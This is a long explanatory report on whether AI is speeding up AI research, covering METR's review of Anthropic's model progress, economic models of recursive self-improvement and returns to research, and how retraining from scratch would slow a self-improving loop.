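The exponent *a* is the weight of coding in the job. If the researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8ᵃ, which is 2.8 if the weight is one half, 2 if it is one third, and about 1.5 if it is one fifth.

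The result also depends on how valuable the code is. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, eight times the code does only four times as much, and with a weight of one half the uplift falls from 2.8 to 2. Engineers may also merge code that they would not have bothered to write by hand, which is probably less valuable to them than the code they wrote first.

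Asking employees avoids these assumptions, but their answers are even harder to trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes informal Slack polls in which employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double the gain employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

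Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Someone who uses Claude to produce a dozen analyses in the time one used to take may feel 12 times as productive, even if only two of them affect the next model. Faster employees also can't shorten a training run, which takes months.

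METR had already found that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In early 2025, it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers completed 245 tasks in software projects they knew well. They expected AI tools to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed the tools had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI (Marcus, 2025, *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*). The tools are now far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

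How fast models improve depends on both research and how quickly a company enlarges its training runs. Progress can therefore speed up with no change in anyone's productivity, or stay the same if productivity rises sharply while growth in compute slows. Finding out whether models are improving faster requires measuring the models themselves.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's review is the most thorough attempt so far to measure this speed-up. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute that went into each, benchmark scores for unreleased models,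 and Anthropic's own forecasts for future ones. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data.

METR had reasons to expect little change, since improvements tend to get harder to find and much of past progress came from using more compute. A noticeable speed-up would therefore probably need a large increase in something other than compute.

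Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind has to compare models that took different tests, some of them too easy for the newest models and others too hard for the oldest. Epoch AI's version does this by assigning each model an ability *A* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and choosing the numbers that best fit this equation for all the known scores:

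expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

*s* determines how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *s* is 0.1, a model with ability ten points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one twenty points above should score 88 per cent. The second ten points add less to the score but count just as much in the index, so the index can keep rising steadily as models approach a perfect score on any one test.

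METR then compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so at the later rate the company would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The figure describes the rate of improvement, so it doesn't mean that Claude became twice as capable.

| Figure | Ratio to the earlier rate | What it takes into account |
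|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | Anthropic's models, with October 2025 as the turning point |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Chance variation around the main estimate |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different ways of doing the calculation |
| Estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 | Progress outside Anthropic as well |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | All the evidence, including what Anthropic kept secret |

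The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers random scatter but not the possibility that METR chose the wrong way to do the analysis. Other choices give results as low as 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project shared METR's overall judgement.

The AECI is also weighted towards tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less sure about broader, vaguer ones. This matters because much research has no answer that a program can check. METR thinks the index may also understate progress, because it has at times risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

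### A steeper line or a single jump?

A single unusually good model can look like a lasting acceleration, and only later models can show whether the pace has changed. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 9. The index rises 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual rate, but only 10 the next year.

In the spring of 2026, there had been too few model releases to show whether progress was accelerating. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. He thought this could be the start of an acceleration led by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell. Quick releases are also weak evidence of acceleration, since a company can release models more often and improve each one by less.

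METR added three unreleased models to the series, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, but he thinks that explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because it includes these models.

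Much of the case for a lasting change therefore comes from three models that outsiders can't test. These models also provide less evidence than three independently developed models would, because one company trained them all within a few months and probably used many of the same methods.

When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than the figures show, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

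Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose in 2026 at about the same pace as it had since 2024. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its figures, but his findings don't conflict with METR's. The best score in the industry can rise steadily while one company speeds up, especially if that company doesn't release its newest models.

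Epoch AI examined four measures and found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of them: its capabilities index, METR's time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete), and an index of maths benchmarks. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. So a new training method can speed up progress for a long time without AI doing any of the research.

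OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends a different measure of progress, perplexity, as a common standard for the industry alongside other tests. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each fragment that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options each time.

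Pretraining teaches models to predict text, so perplexity reflects a base model's quality more directly than an index that also depends on post-training. Comparing perplexity would therefore help show whether the speed-up extends to base models. Companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and correct for differences in how the models split it into tokens. Even then, a model's usefulness may not improve by the same amount as its text prediction.

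### What is causing the speed-up

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute doesn't explain why the models began to improve faster. That compute has kept growing, but its growth did not speed up.

The rest of the research process must therefore have sped up by more than overall progress did. If half of earlier progress came from growth in compute, and that half continued at the same pace, the other half would have to come three times as fast for overall progress to double. If compute had accounted for 70 per cent, the remaining 30 per cent would have to come more than four times as fast. So a company's employees could be much more than twice as productive while its models improve only twice as fast, though this doesn't make the employees' figure of 12 more reliable.

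The exclusion applies only to training compute. A company can add chips for running experiments, or for running Claude as a research assistant, without enlarging its training runs.

A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a single research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't explain why it has lasted. This is more convincing for a breakthrough than for hiring, because new employees keep working after the year they join. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so a company would probably have to keep hiring faster than before to sustain faster progress.

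METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. With progress at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9 times that rate. AI would account for about 0.7 of this, raising the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, and everything else would account for the remaining 0.2.

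Interviews and surveys also led METR to think that using AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. But this evidence relies partly on people's impressions of their own speed, which METR finds hard to interpret. A direct test would need a comparison group. For example, Anthropic could give some research teams only an older model for several months, then compare how much they and the other teams improved the next model.

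Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. For now, Anthropic's process resembles the weaker forms of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps people build the next.

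METR found no strong evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would halt progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it learned more.

### Anthropic's threshold and the missing evidence

Whether progress has doubled also affects the precautions Anthropic has promised to take. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research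 rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

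In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold. Anthropic later said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and has not seen the secret evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

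Her conclusion is reasonable but depends on how strictly one reads both conditions. If AI has to produce the whole doubling, it falls short, because METR's figures put its contribution at about 1.7 times the old rate. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause of a doubling, 1.9 is close enough to two that the uncertainty matters more than the gap. The speed-up would also be smaller against a faster baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it warns that Anthropic's growth in its early years may have been unusually slow.

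Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had agreed in advance that Anthropic could remove evidence, as long as METR was free to say when it had. METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

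Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

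Anthropic has incentives to report both a large speedup and a small one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster. But crossing its own threshold would commit it to further precautions. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

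Without the missing evidence, it is also unclear which stage of training produced the gains. METR saw data on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but a benchmark index could rise faster because of better base models, better post-training, or both. If most of the gain came from post-training, Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast without yet being much faster at producing better base models.

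## Do gains in AI research compound or die out?

A company that doubles the pace of its research won't necessarily double it again. Better AI gets more research done, but each discovery leaves the next one harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty. The most detailed recent calibration suggests it doesn't yet, but the inputs are so rough that other reasonable choices reverse the result.

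Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on what might happen if AI did all AI research, illustrates both outcomes. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and they never total more than eight months, however many there are. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers required less than doubles and slows down if it more than doubles.

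### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published a general version of this calculation in 1995. He was writing about whole economies, but researchers have since applied it to software:

rate of discovery = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The rate of discovery is how much *A* rises in a year.

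The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. The field then needs more and more researchers to keep growing at a constant rate.

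Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If each doubling of *A* lets the chips run twice as many equally good researchers, *L* rises in step with *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate of *A* rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. When it rises, it doubles after 1/(λ − β) doublings of *A*. In Forethought's accelerating example, λ is 1 and β is about 0.58, so the growth rate doubles after about 2.4 doublings of *A*.

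Letting *L* rise with *A* assumes that models become more efficient to run as they become more efficient to train. *A* measures the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Forethought estimates that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months. Its evidence on running efficiency is less direct because it relies on prices, which also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits.

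### Estimates of the return to research

Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If the return is above 1, a fully automated loop would speed up.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated this return for the US economy and several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. The table includes linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within given limits, and SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic problems.

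| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
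| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover 90 per cent of the probability. They are wide because Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress in each field, an average over several years. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and those programs have little in common with language models.

Stockfish has much better data, with 255 measurements of progress. Fitting the whole equation to the data gives a return of 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. At those values, progress in an automated Stockfish project would slow to half its initial pace after about 12 doublings of efficiency. A simpler method gives a badly wrong answer. The program's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year while testing effort grew by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, which would mean rapid acceleration.

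A return above 1 also doesn't determine how fast progress would accelerate. With a return of 1.4, the pace doubles after 3.5 doublings of efficiency if λ is 1, but after seven if λ is 0.5. These cases are often impossible to tell apart because research effort and efficiency tend to rise together. In the US data, the two are so closely correlated that 67 years of figures are worth only about three observations for separating λ from β. The same data aren't even enough to be confident that more researchers speed up progress.

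Measuring research effort by counting researchers can also inflate the estimated return. If much of the past progress in computer vision came from fast-growing compute for experiments, the estimate wrongly attributes that progress to researchers.

Forethought starts from the computer vision result but thinks it leaves out several sources of progress. Fine-tuning and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which might double the return. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Forethought therefore puts the return at roughly 1 to 4, then lowers it to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could move the estimate across the threshold.

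Even at the low end of that range, where gains die out, progress can be fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still become about 30 times better in under a year. At the high end, with a return of 3, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The return must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what any fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no good reason to think this limit is only slightly above the level of human researchers.

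### How much each ECI point must add

The calculations so far describe a laboratory where AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, the loop also depends on how much a better model adds to total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace an improvement once around the loop, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this product is greater than 1:

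return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability as *e* raised to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimate that its elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency is 6.5, which means that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. This estimate comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, so it assumes that better algorithms help just as much as more compute.

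Nobody has measured the middle term well, but we can use the other two to calculate how large it would have to be for gains to compound. Each ECI point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold uplift is about 9 per cent per point:

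ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

At that rate, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.56 per cent, which is a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold uplift.

Other uplift figures give very different results. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, the code merged per person at Anthropic rose about eightfold, and staff in the October polls reported a gain of about 12 times. The last column of the table uses another estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year. Using this estimate raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1.

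| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Added effort per point | Loop strength with a return of 1 | Loop strength with a return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 times | 13% | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 | 2.12 |

With the higher return, even a fourfold uplift would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the estimate of the return could just as easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues calculated it by dividing growth rates, a method that overestimated the return for Stockfish about threefold. If the true return is one third, a twelvefold uplift gives a loop strength of only 0.34. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, because laboratories run far more coding agents. That would lower the return unless efficiency gains have sped up too.

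The last row doesn't mean that Anthropic crossed the threshold in October, because the staff in those polls were rating a newer model than Opus 4.8. The newer model presumably has a higher ECI score. If it scores 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the required uplift is nearly 22-fold. The original calibration has a similar mismatch, because it combines a survey from the release of Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8.

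Averaging over 16 points can hide a recent change in the other direction. If AI made engineers only 1.1 times as productive over the first eight points, the rise from 1.1 to four over the last eight averages 16 per cent per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

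### Why staff estimates are a weak input

Staff estimates are unreliable, as METR's trial with programmers showed. They also cover only part of research effort, leaving out the chips that run experiments.

Spending gives a rough idea of how large that part is. If a company divides its budget well, the share it spends on an input roughly equals that input's elasticity. By one estimate, salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a model. Making staff four times as productive would then multiply total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, so effort would rise by 3 per cent per ECI point instead of 9.

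Another calculation doesn't rely on surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one more ECI point is worth as much as running about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. The effect on research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. A company would have to spend about half its research budget on running them to reach the threshold if the figure is 30 per cent, and even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough if it is 15 per cent.

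This suggests the threshold is further away than the fourfold survey figure implies. But the range of 15 to 30 per cent combines results from two studies of different tasks and model generations, and companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on AI researchers.

### Faster progress without self-sustaining acceleration

A loop well below the threshold can still make progress much faster, as long as a company keeps adding people and chips. Suppose the loop strength is 0.5 and the growing inputs alone would improve models by 10 per cent a year. The better models do enough research to add another 5 per cent, which adds a further 2.5, and so on towards a total of 20 per cent. AI has doubled the pace, but progress would gradually slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

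METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before fits this pattern. If nothing else had changed, a loop strength of about 0.47 would eventually produce that speed-up. So even if AI caused all of it, the speed-up would not show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout.

Slow progress doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a loop just above the threshold speeds up so gradually at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Progress that kept speeding up after staff and compute had stopped growing would be clear evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Without that evidence, researchers would have to measure each link in the loop over several generations of models.

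### Growth spurts

Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there. AI is likely to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary growth spurts. In their example, training consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI can improve only *A*₂. If both start at 2, overall efficiency *A* is 1. Doubling *A*₂ to 4 raises *A* to 1.33. Further doublings raise *A* to 1.6, 1.78 and 1.88, but it can never reach 2. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in *A*₂ raises *A* by 0.5 per cent. When *A*₂ is 32, the same improvement raises *A* by only about 0.06 per cent.

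Someone who measured the loop during the first doubling could therefore find real acceleration and wrongly expect it to continue. It would continue only if AI also began to improve the other process. A low ceiling on improvement can also keep early acceleration from lasting. For example, training code that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's 2026 apple-picking model gives another reason to expect spurts. In the model, agents quickly find the improvements that are easy for them, and further searching then yields very little. In METR's test on the NanoGPT contest, the agents' gains mostly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, which fits the model.

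This is stronger evidence against acceleration from running more copies of an agent than against acceleration from building more capable agents. If an agent has run out of ideas, running more copies of it won't help much, even if better software means the copies need very little compute. A more capable agent might still find improvements that the old one couldn't, as happened in METR's test.

Burtsev describes a broader limit, the most that a whole approach to building AI can achieve. In his equations, improvements get harder to find as capability nears that limit. If today's capability is 0 and the limit is 1, one version of the equations makes further progress twice as hard at 0.5 as at the start, and five times as hard at 0.8. A loop that began at 2.5 times the threshold would still be above it at 0.5 but would fall below it past 0.6. A major scientific advance could raise the limit and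 restart the process. In a loop that redesigns base models, a new architecture might be such an advance.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities and distinguish them from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. An AI system could become extremely good at speeding up training code while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check, such as managing a company.

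To cover this, the equation needs an extra term for how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capabilities changes over time. Suppose the narrow loop reaches 1.2 against a threshold of 1, so algorithmic progress is speeding up. If every 1 per cent gain in efficiency also weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is only 0.9, so they would keep improving, but more and more slowly. This could happen if broad capabilities depended on data that better algorithms can't supply.

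Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software alongside slow progress in messier fields. METR's finding about Anthropic's models also covers only well-specified tasks, so an acceleration that shows up in measurements may be mostly narrow.

The separation between narrow and broad gains might not last. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores could, for instance, discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would probably be useful almost everywhere.

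### Delays and progress at other laboratories

The Jones equation takes no account of the time it takes to turn a discovery into a better AI researcher. Burtsev adds this delay, along with the possibility that some discoveries never reach the next model. His measure of the loop is a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that effect that survives testing and development, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1. With *a* at 0.3 and σ at 0.2, *R* is 1.5 if none of the effect is lost. If failed tests or slow reviews remove half the effect, *R* falls to 0.75 and the gains die out.

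The length of the cycle doesn't change whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. With *R* at 1.5, an extra gain can grow by at most half in each cycle. If a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year, no matter how much research the company does. A three-month cycle would raise that maximum to about 5. Retraining a base model is one source of delay in each cycle. The endless doublings within eight months in Forethought's example are possible only if the cycle keeps getting shorter.

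Burtsev's equations also allow for several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.1. The industry would then be above the threshold even though each laboratory alone would be below it. A calibration based on one company could miss this effect.

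These numbers are illustrations, and Burtsev presents his own scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. Nobody yet knows how much of one laboratory's progress reaches the others. That amount may also fall, since laboratories that want to protect a lead have good reason to share less.

### When better AI pays for more compute

Better AI also earns money, which can buy more chips and data. In an April 2026 working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues analysed the combined effect of this economic feedback and feedback from research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found that growth accelerates by itself if the dominant eigenvalue of a table of elasticities is above 1. Each elasticity measures how strongly one input, such as algorithmic efficiency or training compute, speeds up the growth of another, and the dominant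 eigenvalue combines all these effects into one number.

Several loops can therefore be strong enough together even when none is strong enough alone. For example, the fourfold uplift gives a loop strength of 0.56. If two thirds of research spending went on compute, and each additional ECI point also increased the company's compute budget by a little over 4 per cent, the total would pass 1. The money would buy larger training runs, more experiments and more AI researchers. If revenue rose strongly enough with capability, this spending could produce acceleration even without any improvement in algorithms.

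Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated this wider condition. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which suggests the effect on a single company could be strong. But investors have paid for much of the spending based on what they expect AI to earn, and those expectations could change quickly.

The economy as a whole shows little sign of such a loop so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. Economic feedback is also likely to be slower than feedback through software, because customers have to adopt the technology and pay for it before AI companies can spend the money on more chips.

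## How much would retraining from scratch slow the loop?

Retraining would slow a loop that redesigns base models, but it probably wouldn't stop the loop from speeding up. Estimates range from about a fifth more time to more than triple the time. Much of the difference depends on whether developers can shorten training runs as research gets faster.

A better prompt can help with research within minutes, and fine-tuning can help within days, but a better architecture helps only after a new base model has been pretrained, post-trained and tested. Until then, the old model keeps doing the research. The Jones equation leaves out this delay.

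The most direct analysis of the delay is Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Davidson calls it a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Its two calculations give quite different answers.

### One doubling spent on shorter runs

Davidson roughly estimates that once AI does all AI research, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then treats each generation of AI as two consecutive steps, improving the software and retraining the model. The overall pace doubles only if both steps take half as long.

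Five doublings of efficiency halve the time the first step takes, because they produce AI that does research twice as fast. Halving the second step takes one more doubling. A developer would normally use a twofold gain in training efficiency to make a better model with the same compute, but it could instead train an equally good model with half the compute, in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

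Suppose each generation takes nine months of research and three months of training. After six doublings, research takes four and a half months and training one and a half, so a new model arrives every six months. If training still took three months, the cycle could be at most four times as fast as it was at the start, even with instant research.

Retraining from scratch always adds one to the number of efficiency doublings needed before the pace of progress doubles. This matters most when progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of efficiency, for example, it takes two with retraining. But the extra doubling never turns an accelerating loop into a slowing one.

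### From 5 months to 16

Davidson's second calculation is a spreadsheet model that starts just after a developer has spent 100 days training an AI that can do all AI research. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every discovery takes effect immediately, which is a reasonable assumption for better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model.

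In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to further training. The AI's productivity rises in step with its effective training compute, which is the total compute used to train it, with compute used after the algorithms improved counting for more. Progress is slow at first because new training is added to the 100 days' worth already done. Over the next 60 days, half the chips do 30 days' worth of training. Better algorithms make that count about double, so it adds about 60 days' worth to the original 100, a rise of about 60 per cent.

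The table shows how long each version takes to reach unbounded capability, the point at which its equations go to infinity. *N* is the number of efficiency doublings needed to double the pace, and *T* is the number of months the first doubling would take if the amount of AI labour stayed fixed.

| *N* | *T* | *N* × *T* ÷ ln 2 | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day first run | Months with a 30-day first run |
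|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The third column isn't from the note, but it roughly reproduces the results without retraining. If efficiency *A* starts at 1, it initially grows at a rate of ln 2 ÷ *T*. Because that rate doubles with every *N* doublings of *A*, it becomes

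growth rate of *A* = (ln 2 ÷ *T*) × *A*^(1/*N*)

Adding up the time that each further gain takes, from *A* = 1 to infinity, gives *N* × *T* ÷ ln 2.

The formula's result depends heavily on the starting pace. Davidson assumes that efficiency doubles about once a month at the start, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and an *N* of about 2.6, and gets nearly 17 months without any retraining. Both estimates count from the point when AI has fully automated AI research.

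There are other reasons to treat the 16 months as a rough figure. Davidson gives the rise in effective training compute over the first 200 days as 13-fold in his table but 100-fold in his text. The two versions also divide their compute differently, so some of the delay may come from having less compute for research. The model never really retrains from scratch, since the original 100 days of training still count towards the total. Starting again from random weights would discard that training and, all else equal, take longer. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version with true retraining, but gives no results from it.

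### Why the two calculations disagree

If retraining only raised *N* from three to four, the formula would give about seven months. The spreadsheet gives 16 months because it assumes research is ten times faster but training runs are as long as before. In the formula, developers shorten their runs in proportion as research speeds up, so a 100-day run would last only ten days by the time the spreadsheet starts.

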